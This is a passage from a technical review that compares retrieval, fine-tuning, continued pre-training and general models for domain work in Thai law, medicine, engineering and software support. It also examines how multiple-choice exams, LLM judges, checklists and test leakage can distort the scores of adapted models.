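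The scores that Yang and colleagues report probably understate what continued pre-training can achieve. They trained on raw text and applied LoRA only to parts of the attention layers. Their learning rate of 10⁻⁵ was about a hundredth of the best rate for LoRA in the tests by O'Neill and colleagues. In the EntiGraph experiments, a model trained on 455 million tokens of rewritten text came within about four points of retrieval. The results from Yang and colleagues are still useful because they show that a cheap run over raw text adds little, and many firms would try that first. A later section covers Hitachi's comparison of its trained model with retrieval on real support questions.

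### Looking up relations instead of passages

Retrieval can also search a database of facts. *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models* (Klila, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of 3.4 million medical concepts and 34.2 million relations between them, built from a US government collection of medical vocabularies. The researchers turned the graph into about 100 million words of text, which they used to continue pre-training BERT, a general masked-word model, and BioBERT, a version already trained on biomedical papers. Separately, they used a program to look up the relations relevant to each question and add them to the prompt for Llama 3 8B.

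On BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, continued pre-training raised BERT from 66.6% to 71.6%, and graph retrieval raised Llama from 75.0% to 80.0%. Because the two models are very different, these equal gains can't show which method is better. The test also has only 140 questions, so a five-point gain is seven more correct answers. BioBERT, which had already been pre-trained on biomedical text, fell from 79.7% to 75.6%. On PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of medical papers, BERT gained 2.3 points, BioBERT 1.4 and Llama 3.2.

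One of their examples shows why readers need to be able to inspect the evidence. Asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, Llama answered no. With the graph it answered yes, which the test counts as correct. But the relations it received only linked the drug and the disease to the same vocabulary, CTRP Terminology, which is no evidence that the drug works. A doctor who saw this chain of relations could reject it, whereas a trained model would have given the same "yes" with nothing to inspect.

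### Filling gaps that fine-tuning leaves

Continued pre-training works better when someone first identifies what the model is missing. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested fine-tuned models on examples from the models' training data, rewritten as multiple-choice questions, and found that the models still failed on an average of 15.3% of them.

Where the base model lacked the necessary facts, Xue and colleagues collected about 20 background documents on each unfamiliar subject, using the WikiData database, Google and OpenAI's o1 model. They continued pre-training on a mixture of one part of this text to four parts of general text, then repeated the fine-tuning. They report gains of 9.4% to 14.1% on medical, legal and financial tests.

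The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Points are more likely, because it elsewhere reports a rise from 82.3% to 85.1% as "+2.8%". An appendix gives smaller gains from the background reading, of 7.9 to 8.7 on four tests, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 from extending fine-tuning from two passes to ten. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but in both sets of figures the background reading helped much more than repeating the examples.

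This is close to a best case, because the added text covered exactly what the model had failed to learn. A firm that trains on its whole archive is much less selective. When Xue and colleagues applied the method to another model, OLMo 2 7B, however, its scores fell by between 1.2% and 8.1% on all six general tests, including one of graduate-level science.

### Nine adapted models on Thai law

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of adapted models with general ones. In its benchmark, models must give the verdict, the reasoning and the applicable sections of law for cases from three Thai courts. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 10, using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme. The paper tests 33 models on 500 of these cases in three ways: from memory, with a tool for searching the law, and with the prompt including the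 sections that the court cited.

Nine of the models had extra training in Thai or in law. The table shows how many points each scored above or below a comparable model without that training.

| Adapted model | Compared with | From memory | With search | With the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | +0.51 | +0.83 | +0.82 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | −0.01 | −0.35 | 0.00 |
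| OpenThai 2.0 Legal 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.86 |
| OpenThai 2.0 27B | Qwen3.8 27B | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | GLM 5.3 Flash | −0.17 | +0.63 | +0.59 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | Qwen3 8B | +0.57 | +0.58 | +0.20 |
| Pathumma 8B | Qwen3 8B | +0.54 | +0.50 | +0.13 |
| THaLLE 0.2 8B | Qwen3 8B | +0.01 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | Qwen3 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 | −0.67 |

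From memory, three models gained about half a point and the other six scored about the same as their counterparts or slightly lower. The average gain was 0.1 points out of 10. The last four rows are a looser comparison because Qwen3 8B is a sibling of those models rather than their base.

Changing the base model made far more difference. With search, Qwen3.8 scored 5.48, while Nemotron 3 Super, which has over four times as many parameters, scored 3.23. Search raised Qwen3.8's score by 2.3 points compared with answering from memory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the best model in the test, scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 with search. No open-weight model scored above 6.39.

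The extra training sometimes changed how often a model searched. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni searched 2.9 times per question, but OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which developers trained from it on Thai legal text, never searched. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal searched 16.1 times per question, against 10.3 for its base, and gained 0.63 points with search despite recalling slightly less law without it. A firm that plans to combine training with retrieval should check that its adapted model still uses the search tool. All the models ran with the same prompt, so some adapted models might do better with the prompts their developers intended.

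When given the right sections of the law, the proprietary models agreed with the court in 72–92% of their answers and the open-weight models in 39–79%. The models still had to apply the rule to the facts of the case, which is a decision task. Search can't do this, and most of the extra training in this test didn't make the models better at it.

### Old editions and invented citations

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also measured how quickly legal knowledge goes out of date. Of 156,650 Thai court decisions, 51% cite law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused because the Act did not then include siblings among the eligible heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that uses the current text will conclude that the sister is eligible, which would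 be correct for a new claim but is wrong for the 2014 case.

Thirteen open-weight models scored lower on old cases when they used the current text of the law, by an average of 0.25 points when the law had been amended and 0.79 when it had been repealed. Their scores did not fall when an amendment changed only the wording. An engineer assessing a bridge built in 1995 has a similar problem, because the design followed the code of that time. A retrieval system can store each edition with its dates and search only the relevant one, whereas continued pre-training mixes the editions together.

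Retrieval also makes citations more trustworthy. When Nemotron 3 Nano answered from memory, 44% of the sections it cited did not exist, compared with none of the 6,157 cited by Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest models therefore seldom make up citations to published law, but they need to be given the text of a firm's private procedures to cite the clause numbers correctly.

### C3 AI's case for training

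C3 AI has the strongest published case against relying on search. Its engineers trained Narwhal, a 27-billion-parameter model, on the company's code, which uses its private Type System language. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a language model scoring answers against a checklist. Delgoshaie and colleagues compared Narwhal with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's own test of 97 programming tasks. Each task gives the model an empty function and a description, and automatic tests check the code it writes.

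Narwhal passed 74% of the tasks, while the general models passed 11% with retrieval alone and roughly 60% with tools. Narwhal answered in under a second, compared with about two minutes for the models with tools.

Narwhal's speed advantage is hard to dispute, and it matters to a programmer waiting for a suggestion. Its accuracy advantage over the general models with tools is about 14 tasks, on a test that C3 wrote. Delgoshaie and colleagues don't say whether they kept the 97 functions out of the training code. They also give no results for Narwhal with the same tools, or for its base model without the further training. Both general models now have stronger successors.

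Still, C3's result differs from the one on Thai law for a good reason. Parliament publishes Thai law, and a case usually depends on a few sections that fit easily in a prompt. But writing a working function in an unfamiliar language can require dozens of conventions at once, and a single search may find only some of them. Training puts these conventions into the model's weights.

C3 also benefited from combining a stronger base model with further training. Over five generations of Narwhal, each change to a better base model raised its score on C3's tasks, with the same continued pre-training. Reinforcement learning on questions about the platform then raised its score on a held-out question test from 65% to 83%. This training also added 6 to 8 points on the programming test, which it hadn't targeted.

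### When a stronger general model is enough

A new general model can quickly overtake an adapted one, as several earlier cases show. The unadapted Gemma 4 beat its adapted versions on additive manufacturing, and Llama 3.1 8B beat Hitachi's adapted automotive model without any automotive-specific training.

The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* by Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) tests general models more broadly. Its 57,750 questions cover nine engineering fields and seven question types, including definitions, calculations, troubleshooting and design. Seven models answered over 5,000 of the questions, and three other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5 against a reference.

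GPT-5 averaged 4.48 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.96. Only 0.1% of GPT-5's answers scored 2 or less, compared with 17.8% of Llama's. GPT-5 scored 0.06 points lower on graduate questions than on undergraduate ones, while the smallest models scored at least 0.30 lower. A company that adapts an 8-billion-parameter model for general engineering questions would therefore have to close a large gap to match a model it could rent. Model size is a poor guide to performance, though, because Mistral 7B scored slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B.

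All seven models did worst on design questions. The leading models scored about half a point lower on these than on definitions, and the smaller ones scored over 0.9 points lower.

These marks measure agreement with GPT-5 Mini, which wrote both the questions and the reference answers, and no engineer checked either. Naser and colleagues argue that at most 1.7% of the reference answers are seriously wrong, because the leading models rarely scored badly against them. But if the leading models made the same error as GPT-5 Mini, they would get full marks for it. The benchmark is better evidence of the gap between small and large models than of how close GPT-5 comes to a competent engineer. It also doesn't test adapted models or private knowledge, where the case for training is strongest.

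### Giving a general model engineering tools

Specialised software can add more to a general model than a search system does. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected nine general models to structural analysis programs without training any of them. For example, a user describes a steel frame and its loads, and the language model has to build a computer model of the frame, run the analysis, check the results and write a report.

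Qin and colleagues compared two set-ups on 50 standard tasks, with three attempts each. In one, the models had only general instructions for structural work. In the other, they could also choose from specialised "skills", which are written guides to particular kinds of structure, with rules about what each step must produce. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every required check, including that the computed forces and displacements matched a reference calculation.

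The specialised skills raised the success rate from 22.0% to 82.9%, and all nine language models improved by at least 40 percentage points. With general instructions alone, the language models produced a structural model that looked usable in 87% of attempts, but it matched the reference in only 25%. An engineer who checked only that the file opened would have accepted most of the incorrect structural models.

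Even with the same skills and tools, the models' results ranged from 50.0% for MiniMax-M3 to 97.3% for GLM-5.2, so the choice of general model also mattered a lot. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the test can't show which part of the guidance helped. The standard tasks also give complete instructions, which real clients rarely do.

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning for only one step in a similar system. The system estimates the probability that a structure fails when its loads and material strengths are uncertain. Language models set up the problem and write the code, but an established solver calculates every number. All the models are open-weight and can run on the firm's own computers.

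The only fine-tuned model chooses the calculation method. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000, random simulation needs about 100,000 trials to estimate it to within roughly 10%. At one minute per structural calculation, that takes over two months. An approximate method might need only a few dozen calculations, but it can be badly wrong if the boundary between safe and failed states is strongly curved. The engineer has to choose before seeing any results, so a solver cannot make the choice. However, someone can label past problems with the method that suited them and use these as training examples.

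This design is still unusual. Jeon and colleagues list 18 earlier language-model systems for construction and related engineering, and 13 of them used no fine-tuning.

### Which conditions favour which option

A firm that hasn't yet chosen an approach can also use the three settings in *NitiBench+* as a diagnostic. It can collect a hundred real questions with agreed answers and have a general model answer them from memory, then with a search system, and then with the right passages supplied by hand. If the model succeeds only when it is given the right passages, the search system needs work. If it fails even then, better search won't help, and the firm should try a stronger model or add tools before it pays for training.

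Retrieval suits work where the answer is in a document, the document changes, or somebody must check the source. Torque settings, code clauses and warranty terms usually meet all three conditions. Retrieval works less well when a task depends on many conventions at once, as C3 found with its programming language.

A stronger general model is the best choice when the necessary knowledge is public and the reasoning is the difficult part. It needs no preparation, which suits a firm that asks only a few hundred questions a month. Confidentiality can rule it out, unless a strong open-weight model is good enough.

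Fine-tuning suits narrow, frequent tasks with agreed answers, such as filling in a fault report or choosing a calculation method. Several hundred good examples may be enough. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, and the firm has to write new examples when the procedure changes.

Continued pre-training makes sense for a firm with a large body of private text in a language or notation that general models handle badly, particularly if many tasks depend on it. C3's code and the German plant logs are examples. The firm also needs people who can rewrite the text, limit how much the model forgets, and repeat the work when a better base model appears.

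Fast responses and low running costs can justify either kind of training. If F is the cost of adapting a model, and each question costs $c_g$ with the general model and $c_a$ with the adapted one, the training pays for itself after

$$N = \frac{F}{c_g - c_a}$$

questions. On the Thai legal questions with search, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost 13.4 cents per answer and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model, cost 2.4 cents. Suppose a firm spent $100,000 adapting a model that then cost as little to run as DeepSeek's and answered as well as OpenAI's. It would need about 909,000 questions to recover the money. Compared with Claude Fable 5.2, at $1.74 per answer, it would need about 58,000. A help desk might reach that in a year, but a design office probably wouldn't before a better general model came out.

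## What the usual tests of adapted models measure

The break-even calculation above assumes that the adapted model answers as well as the general one it replaces. Developers usually check this by scoring the model on a multiple-choice exam, asking a language model (an LLM judge) which of two answers is better, or marking answers against an expert's checklist. For the cracked weld, the exam would list four possible causes, the judge would compare two repair plans, and the checklist would include points such as naming hydrogen. All three scores can rise without the model getting better at the work.

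### Choosing from a list

Multiple-choice tests give models a set of options that an engineer looking at a cracked plate doesn't have. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) measured how much the options help by putting 2,576 medical exam questions to twelve models, first with the options and then without. Another model compared the free answers with the official ones. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. MedGemma 4B and 27B, versions of Google's Gemma with extra medical training, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

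Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer options. Their test can't show this, because it didn't include ordinary Gemma, whose score may have dropped as far. In *ROUNDS* (2026), two Med42 medical models lost 40 and 42 points on a set of skin diagnoses when the options were removed, but the general Qwen3-4B lost 54. Part of any drop may also come from questions that can't be answered without their options, such as those asking which of four statements is false.

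Multiple-choice options raise the scores of small models more than those of large ones. In the twelve-model test, each developer's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them. Most firms that adapt a model choose a small one, so a multiple-choice exam can understate the gap between their model and a large general one.

Models can sometimes find the right option without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) describes poor ways of doing this, such as picking the option that doesn't belong with the others, and respectable ones, such as inferring the missing question and answering it.

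The order of the options can also change a model's score. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the options in most of the medical tests in *Medmarks*. On one small test, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points between shuffled runs, but by only 2 when the order stayed the same. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to the order. In an extreme case, Hitachi's automotive model chose option C almost every time after continued pre-training. Warner and colleagues also noticed that medically fine-tuned models often ignored instructions about answer format, so a strict marking program would have counted some of their correct answers as wrong. The next section covers engineering exams that separate recall from reasoning.

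### Sounding right before knowing more

Doll and colleagues tracked multiple-choice accuracy and an LLM judge's preferences through the same training runs. They trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for one pass over 7.3 million German medical web documents (9.5 billion tokens). They saved 18 checkpoints of each model during training and merged each checkpoint with the original model.

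Every copy then answered German multiple-choice questions on medicine. It also answered 216 open medical requests, and GPT-5 mini compared its replies with those of the unadapted model. To compare how fast the two scores improved, Doll and colleagues fitted a curve to each:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A-y_0)\left(1-e^{-x/\tau}\right) \qquad c_{90} = \tau \ln 10$$

Here y is the score after x billion tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level at which the curve flattens, and τ sets how quickly it gets there. The model has made 90% of its gain at c₉₀, the value of x at which $e^{-x/\tau}$ falls to 0.1. The medians mentioned earlier, 1.7 billion tokens for the judge's preferences and 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy, are values of c₉₀. A model that matched both medians would have made only about two thirds of its multiple-choice gain by the time it had made 90% of its preference gain.

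The same judge also rated five qualities of the replies. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end of training, most visibly in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. A separate check, which used no judge, compared how often each token appeared in the replies before and after adaptation. It found that 90% of the change in vocabulary was complete after a median of 1.9 billion tokens, so the models had picked up the style of German medical writing before they had learned most of what they could from it.

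This makes one of the study's most attractive results harder to interpret. The 7B model's preference score against the unadapted Qwen2.5 14B rose from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 means parity. Some of that gain probably comes from style.

The third measure was HealthBench, a set of about 5,000 health conversations with checklists written by physicians. Doll and colleagues used 180 of them in German. Only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of 1, and Qwen3 0.6B rose from about 0.01 to no more than 0.05. These two also had the clearest multiple-choice gains, so the two measures that depend most on content gave consistent results. The three larger Qwen3 models all finished below their starting scores.

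The evidence for the difference in speed is only suggestive. The curves fitted both measures well enough in only six models, and preferences levelled off first in five of them. If the two measures really improved at the same speed, a difference at least this consistent would turn up about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), just above the usual 5% threshold. The 216 requests and 151 of the 180 checklist conversations were machine translations, and no doctor checked any answer. Doll and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini as judge because it often agreed with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 100 pairs of replies. The vocabulary check is the best support for their reading because it doesn't depend on the judge's preferences or medical knowledge.

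Experts who read answers closely have noticed the same gap between how an answer sounds and how good it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on models that attempted the entrance exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examiners said of one model's answer that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Factual correctness averaged 72%, and legal reasoning averaged less than 40%.

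### Errors that checklists overlook

A checklist bases marks only on content that its writers thought of and the grader can recognise. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well three language models could detect errors in medical answers using checklists. The hardest errors to detect included wrong thresholds, wrong doses, overconfidence and failure to ask for missing information. Comparable errors in welding advice would be giving a preheat above the limit for the steel and making a recommendation without asking how the electrodes had been stored.

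The wording of checklist items also affects the score. If an item requires the answer to recommend dry electrodes *and* protect the bush, an answer that does only one earns nothing, but it would earn full credit if the item said *or*. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that splitting such items and marking the same answers again changed scores by up to 15.9 points on the affected conversations. The order of the six models tested did not change, so a flawed checklist may still rank models correctly even when its scores are unreliable.

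Changing the grader also changes the scores. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Gemma 4 31B graded one group of HealthBench items 6.4 points lower than the original grader, GPT-4.1, but was more lenient on items specific to a single conversation. Because no single correction can account for both differences, a company's own HealthBench score isn't comparable with one published under a different grader.

Developers often defend an automatic grader by reporting how often it agrees with another grader. Two graders who mark most items as met will often agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

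$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two graders each mark 80% of items as met, pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they agree on 84% of items, kappa is only 0.5. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points. It also cites a test in which models covered more than two thirds of the checklist items on average, but the best model scored only 33.4 on the task as a whole.

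### Medical models against their base models

Medicine has the longest record of comparing adapted models with their base models. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) used 13 sets of medical questions to retest seven medical models from 2023 and 2024, built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured the medical models, because models are sensitive to small prompt details and developers tend to tune the prompt for their own model.

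"Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models: Are We Making Progress?" compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and tuned the prompt separately for each. For each model and question set, it tried 11 prompt formats with 10 different sets of three worked examples and kept the combination that did best on separate validation questions. To account for chance, it drew 10,000 random resamples of the test questions and counted a win only if the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy lay entirely above zero. The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

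A follow-up by Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, shows how much the results depend on the test method. When the prompts contained no worked examples, medical models won 9.0% of comparisons on medical knowledge. When the researchers tuned the prompt only for the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, the figure rose to 74.2%. The differences between prompts could be trivial. For example, one model did best when a line of hash signs introduced the question, and another did best when asterisks surrounded the word "Question".

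Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned each medical model and its base on the same training questions for each test. The medical models then beat their bases in 53.8% of the knowledge comparisons, by an average of only 1.6 points, and lost none. On questions about real clinical notes, which are closer to hospital work, 90.7% of the comparisons were ties. Medical pre-training had helped a little with exam knowledge but hardly at all with reading patients' records.

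The results are partly different for later models. Warner and colleagues compared newer medical models with general ones on 19 tests whose answers a program can check. The scores below are win rates, which show how often, on average, a model beat the others in the study.

| General model | Medical model | Win rate, general | Win rate, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
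| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Four of the five medical models did better. The exception, Baichuan-M3, beat Qwen3 235B on open-ended questions, by 0.568 to 0.516. However, the gains are less certain than they look. In another table in the same paper, Ling and AntAngelMed have almost the same score, at 0.487 and 0.489. Baichuan-M2 learned to reason at length before answering, which its base model doesn't do. A newer general Qwen model scored 0.559, although Baichuan-M2 beat it on open-ended questions. Warner and colleagues also used the same prompts for all the models, which may explain some of the differences.

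Good medical adaptation now usually beats the base model, but other comparisons from 2026 suggest that the gains are clearest in small models and in answering from memory. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), MedGemma 4B diagnosed better than Gemma in most specialties, but the 27-billion-parameter version had no advantage in kidney medicine, neurology or radiology. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical reviews. LLM judges preferred MedGemma's conclusions when the models worked from memory, but found no significant difference when both models had the source material. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), however, a medically fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did worse than the general version on medical jargon and was more overconfident.

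### Questions the model has seen before

Public exam questions circulate widely online, so a model may have trained on them, a problem called leakage or contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of it by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. The two strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest reconstructed 9.3%.

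Models were also more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 without. Familiarity therefore seems to help, but it can't explain most of the scores, because the largest group of questions for every model was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. Reconstruction is an imperfect sign of leakage, since a model with enough knowledge of the subject can infer much of a question from four distinctive drug names.

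Test questions can leak into the data used for further training, as well as into the original training data. Some of the Med42 models had trained on the exam collections that researchers normally use for testing, so Jeong and colleagues left those models out of the knowledge comparisons. Researchers usually guard against leakage by deleting any training document that shares a long run of words with a test question, as Thomson Reuters did, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

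### Training guided by the test

A test can become unreliable even if none of its questions leak. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests them on 1,000 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If these chance errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 2 points too high, and the team will report the excess as progress. The error grows when the team repeats this for every decision about data, learning rate and merging.

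Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026) adapts a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model to help buyers find industrial products such as pumps and steel parts. The company tested the model on IndustryBench, its own set of 2,049 questions about industrial terms, standards and safety. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3. The average score was 1.64 before adaptation, 1.80 after continued pre-training and 2.12 after supervised fine-tuning.

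Alibaba removed exact copies of the test questions from the training data and searched for runs of words that the two shared. However, it says that the errors earlier versions made on IndustryBench guided its choice of training data, so it calls the benchmark a development tool rather than a blind test. In one trial, a smaller model scored 54.6 out of 100 on IndustryBench after training on raw documents, 57.2 when the documents were rewritten in a single style and 58.8 when they were rewritten in several styles. The final recipe used several styles, so IndustryBench can't give an unbiased estimate of how well that recipe works.

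The comparison with other models has further weaknesses. IndustryLLM scored 2.12, slightly above the 2.11 of Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than ten times its size. But IndustryLLM reasoned at length before answering, and most of the other models probably didn't. The fairest baseline in the table may be Qwen's own instruction-following version of the same 35-billion-parameter model. It scored 1.90, which would make IndustryLLM's gain 0.22 instead of 0.48. Qwen3-Max marked the answers and had also rewritten many of the training documents, so IndustryLLM may have picked up phrasing that Qwen3-Max rates highly.

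Alibaba has better evidence from a narrower task, turning buyers' requests into structured product requirements. It fine-tuned two versions of the model in the same way, one with continued pre-training and one without. The version with continued pre-training matched the reference exactly 2.97 percentage points more often (95% interval 2.11 to 3.86). In randomised trials on the live marketplace, the value of sales also rose by 4.25% and the number of satisfied inquiries by 8.3%. These trials compared whole systems, and the new inquiry system answered in 1.5 seconds instead of six or seven, so customers may have been responding partly to its speed.

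## Controlled tests of recall against engineering judgement

Most exam questions need both recall and judgement, so a single exam score can't show which one training has improved. An experiment can separate them only by scoring the same model on each, before and after training. Studies of software support, engineering drawings and robot mechanisms did this in 2026, and in each, training improved recall or recognition more reliably than judgement.

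### Ten questions the help desk could not answer

JP1 is software that schedules and monitors a company's routine computing jobs. Earlier work at Hitachi had tested adapted models on JP1 only with multiple-choice questions. Tsunokake and colleagues used ten real customer questions that service desk staff had found too hard and passed on to JP1 experts. The 193 training documents were 105 manuals, 42 sets of release notes and 46 shorter references. Training changed all the weights of the base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

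The team interviewed a JP1 expert to write checklists of what a correct answer must contain. A question with several solutions could have more than one checklist, and an answer passed if it met every condition on any one checklist. A language model marked the answers, and in a trial it disagreed with an expert on three of 100.

To find which step of answering failed, the team gave the model the ideal result of a step and measured how much the success rate rose. The team wrote the examples below to resemble its confidential data. They come from a question about how many jobs finished normally the previous day.

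| What the prompt adds to the question | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Recall the facts, draw a conclusion, write the answer |
| The relevant manual passages | The "ajsreport" command outputs performance reports. A certain counter records nested groups of jobs that ended normally. | Draw a conclusion, write the answer |
| The conclusions | Run "ajsreport" and check three named counters. | Write the answer |

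If s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the success rates in the three rows, the shortfall from a perfect score splits into three parts:

$$1 - s_0 = \underbrace{(s_1 - s_0)}_{\text{recall}} + \underbrace{(s_2 - s_1)}_{\text{reasoning}} + \underbrace{(1 - s_2)}_{\text{composing}}$$

In *Is micro domain-adaptive pre-training for LLMs effective in real-world operations?*, an article for the company's website, Tsunokake reports that after three passes over the documents, the adapted model succeeded 39% of the time with no help. The base model reached that rate only when its prompt included the right manual passages. Those passages no longer improved the adapted model's results, so training had closed the recall gap.

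The other two gaps remained. The adapted model succeeded considerably more often when given the conclusions, so it had been failing to draw them itself. Its success rate was still well short of 100%, so it also had trouble turning a correct conclusion into a complete answer. GPT-4o, which had no training on the JP1 documents, passed more than 90% of the time when given the conclusions.

Training on the manuals helped this base model only as much as a perfect search system would have. With either method, about six in ten answers would have been wrong.

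Each model wrote ten answers to each of the ten questions, and answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the figures are less precise than 100 independent answers would give. The standard error of the 39% would be about 5 points if the answers were independent, but about 15 if the ten answers to each question always all succeeded or all failed. The 39% is also the best result among several lengths of training, all measured on the same ten questions.

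GPT-4o's 90% probably overstates its ability too. In a pilot, an earlier GPT-4 model answered only seven of the ten questions correctly from the conclusions. The other three needed an expert's way of thinking as well as facts, so the team added guidance to the prompt on how to explain the answer and what to emphasise, which supplied part of the reasoning.

### Keeping the ability to write an answer

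Tsunokake and colleagues also tried one pass of supervised fine-tuning instead of three. The model then predicted the relevant manual passages better, but it did slightly worse on short factual questions about them and succeeded less often when the prompt contained the conclusions. Leaving out the general Japanese text similarly made the model memorise the manuals slightly better but write worse answers.

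Fine-tuning and general text therefore preserved a skill the base model already had. The runs that memorised the manuals best had lost some of their ability to compose an answer, so a team that compared runs by their loss on the manuals would have picked one of the worse recipes.

### What an expert thought of the answers

A JP1 expert rated one answer from each system to each of 20 questions.

| System | Not useful | Useful, but contains misinformation | Very useful, needs changes | Usable as it stands |
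|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Adapted model | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 20 questions, the adapted model gave useful answers to ten, GPT-4o to eight, and the base model to seven, both with and without retrieval. A lead of two or three questions could easily be chance. Only one of the adapted model's ten useful answers was free of misinformation, compared with two each for GPT-4o and the base model with retrieval. The automatic marking would have missed the misinformation, because the checklists test only whether the required information is present.

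Ordinary retrieval did not help the base model in this comparison, although giving it the right passages had helped in the controlled test. The search system may have found the wrong passages, and the base model might match the adapted model if it had a better search system.

The expert also rated the adapted model's answers to ten of the questions when the prompt included the conclusions. Three answers were usable without changes, up from none, but five still contained misinformation. A support engineer would have to check such answers line by line even when the model had been given the right solution.

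### From naming a part to judging a change

*EngIntervene*, the engineering benchmark, has four levels that separate recognition from judgement. Each question includes at least one image, such as a drawing, a wiring diagram or a photograph of equipment. Most of the material comes from licensing and certification exams.

- **Identifying** (2,149 questions): choose which of four options names a part, its function or its purpose.
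- **Relating** (420 questions): explain how the parts work together, for example by tracing a flow or a load.
- **Diagnosing** (420 questions): say what is wrong, where it is, which constraint it violates and what could follow.
- **Judging a change** (240 questions): choose, check, propose or rank modifications without breaking anything that must stay intact.

Models answer the last three kinds of question in their own words, and another model marks the answers against a list of criteria. For design changes, the benchmark reports both the share of criteria met and the share of answers that meet every condition with no critical error.

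The benchmark's developers fine-tuned three small models with LoRA on engineering reference answers and compared each with its original version. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Identifying | Relating | Diagnosing | Judging a change, criteria met | Judging a change, fully valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 44.9 → 49.8 | 29.2 → 14.2 | 32.2 → 19.2 | 43.2 → 31.6 | 9.4 → 4.2 |
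| InternVL3.5 8B | 38.6 → 43.7 | 22.4 → 13.1 | 22.1 → 16.7 | 40.4 → 34.2 | 8.3 → 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 42.5 → 45.9 | 18.1 → 12.7 | 16.3 → 14.8 | 33.0 → 28.0 | 4.2 → 4.2 |

The diagnosis scores for Qwen3.5 4B are calculated from its average over the four levels. Every model got better at identifying parts and worse at relating them, diagnosing faults and meeting the criteria for a change. The last column is weaker evidence because the counts behind it appear to be small. Its percentages all fit a test set of 96 design changes, which would mean that the number of fully valid answers fell from nine to four for one model and from eight to five for another, and did not fall for the third.

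The identification questions depend heavily on reading a picture, so they don't measure quite the same thing as recalling a manual. When the developers removed the images, five unadapted models lost between 15 and 24 points on identification. The models lost at most about five points on the criteria for design changes, where the text of the question states most of what matters.

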